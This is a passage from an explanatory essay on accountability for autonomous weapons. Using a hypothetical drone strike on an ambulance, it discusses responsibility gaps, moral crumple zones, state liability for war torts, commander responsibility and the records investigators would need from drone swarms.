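The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that cases like this can leave a "responsibility gap". In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned users that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it had learned to behave in ways they could not predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commander for a choice the machine made and the commander could not control. He also argues that the machine itself can't be responsible, because nothing people do to it would count as punishment. Sparrow thinks fighting a just war requires somebody who can justly answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

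Sparrow was writing about machines much more independent than today's drones. In the ambulance case, the error was a known weakness, and a person had switched on the setting that exposed civilians to it. Too many people may be partly responsible here, rather than none. The same happens without autonomous weapons, as when the Pentagon punished nobody after the 2021 Kabul strike. Still, Sparrow's argument has force for a group of weapons that have learned their behaviour and influence one another, because there may be no setting that anybody could recognise as the mistake.

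Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that the wrong person will be blamed, rather than no one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a highly automated system has an accident, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

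In the ambulance case, an inquiry could truthfully report that the operator had ten seconds, saw the turn and failed to press the stop button. If the law said that five seconds were enough for a human decision, the operator would also have to explain why twice the legal minimum was not enough. A law that sets a minimum decision time should therefore state that meeting it does not prove that the operator had a fair chance.

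In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can commit a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so there may be no war criminal to convict. In ordinary law, a court can order compensation for the victim of a tort without finding anyone guilty of a crime. Crootof proposes an equivalent for war that would make states liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons.

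This suits the ambulance case well, because the victims' families would not need to prove which of four parties was most at fault. It would also give the state a financial reason to demand better tests. States have sometimes paid without accepting such a duty. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Enforcement is the main difficulty, because foreign states are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts and few governments would volunteer. Compensation may also be too cheap to change much, since a rich country could treat it as a running cost of war and leave the setting switched on.

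### Answering for the decision to deploy

Armed forces take a simpler view and hold the commander who chooses to use a weapon responsible for what it does. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war. The members of the Geneva convention have also accepted since 2019 that humans remain responsible for the use of such weapons.

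This works well for older weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire cannot know where each shell will land, but knows roughly how far the shells scatter. An officer who fires at a trench 50 metres from a hospital is therefore responsible if a shell hits the hospital, because the officer knew the risk.

When a group of drones reassigns its own tasks, the answer depends on what the software may reassign. If it only changes which drone attacks which of the three approved vehicles, the commander has already made every legally relevant judgment. Responsibility for the attack does not change when one drone takes over from another that was lost.

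A commander who lets the software find new targets of an approved type accepts a risk like the scatter of artillery, and can fairly be held responsible for it only if they know how large it is. ARI's second proposal would help commanders learn this. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would require a document for each AI system listing the gaps in its training data, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. A commander who had read that the software mistakes 2% of ambulances for armoured vehicles, and still let it find replacement targets beside a busy road, would have little excuse. If the developer had concealed the figure, much of the blame would shift to the developer.

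The answer is weakest when the group's behaviour depends on something the commander could not have examined. If armed groups shared data between allies, as in the British experiment of 2026, an American drone could attack an ambulance because a British one had mislabelled it. Or a software update the night before might have made the drones better at recognising tanks but worse at recognising ambulances. Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs "substantially" from what the reviewers approved, and anyone is unlikely to convene three senior officials for a nightly update.

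A commander who deploys a weapon without knowing how it will behave is at fault for that reason alone when the ignorance is obvious, for example when the weapon has never operated in a town. But it is unfair to blame a commander who had good reason to trust the tests if the tests were wrong.

Saying that commanders are responsible also changes little unless somebody investigates their choices. Armies are used to asking an operator why he fired, but they would have to get used to asking a commander why one person was supervising six drones, why the final approach lasted only ten seconds, and who decided that new targets did not need approval. The people who made those choices had much more time to think than the operator did, and their choices determined how long he had to intervene.

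### What the logs would have to show

The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and understand, but it doesn't list what a weapon must record. In the ambulance case, the path of the drone and the time of impact would not be enough. Investigators would also need:

- every change of target, with its time and its cause, such as a lost drone or a vanished vehicle
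- the image that led the software to call the ambulance an armoured vehicle, and the confidence it assigned
- what appeared on the operator's screen at each moment, including other alerts
- every order from the operator, with the times at which it left the console, reached the drone and took effect
- the state of the radio link
- the settings, the software version and the names of the people who chose or approved them

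The record of the operator's screen is the easiest of these to forget. A drone may have logged a doubtful label six seconds before impact, but that doesn't show the operator could have known about the doubt unless it also appeared on the display. Without a record of the other alerts, the operator would seem to have been inattentive for four seconds.

The drone's clock and the control station's clock also have to agree. If the drone's runs 2 seconds behind, an order that arrived 1 second after the drone hit the ambulance can seem to have arrived 1 second before. Investigators might then blame the drone for failing to act on a veto that came too late.

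An attack drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes, so it has to send its records to the control station or to other drones beforehand. Jamming can prevent this, and heavy radio traffic helps an enemy find the group. Designers could have each drone send a short summary and the final image just before an attack and leave the rest of the record-keeping to the control station. When the link is down, another drone in the group could store the summary until the link is restored.

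Even a complete log would not let investigators determine why learned software mistook an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. But if the army keeps the exact version of the software, they can run the same image through it again, then alter the dust, the angle or the markings to see which change corrects the label. They can also test whether the other five drones would have made the same mistake.

The state that carried out the strike would normally hold these records and decide who sees them, as American officials have with the full report on Minab. Families bringing the kind of claim Crootof proposes would need a court or an independent investigator with access to the logs. Governments will resist this because an enemy could learn from the same data how to fool the weapon.
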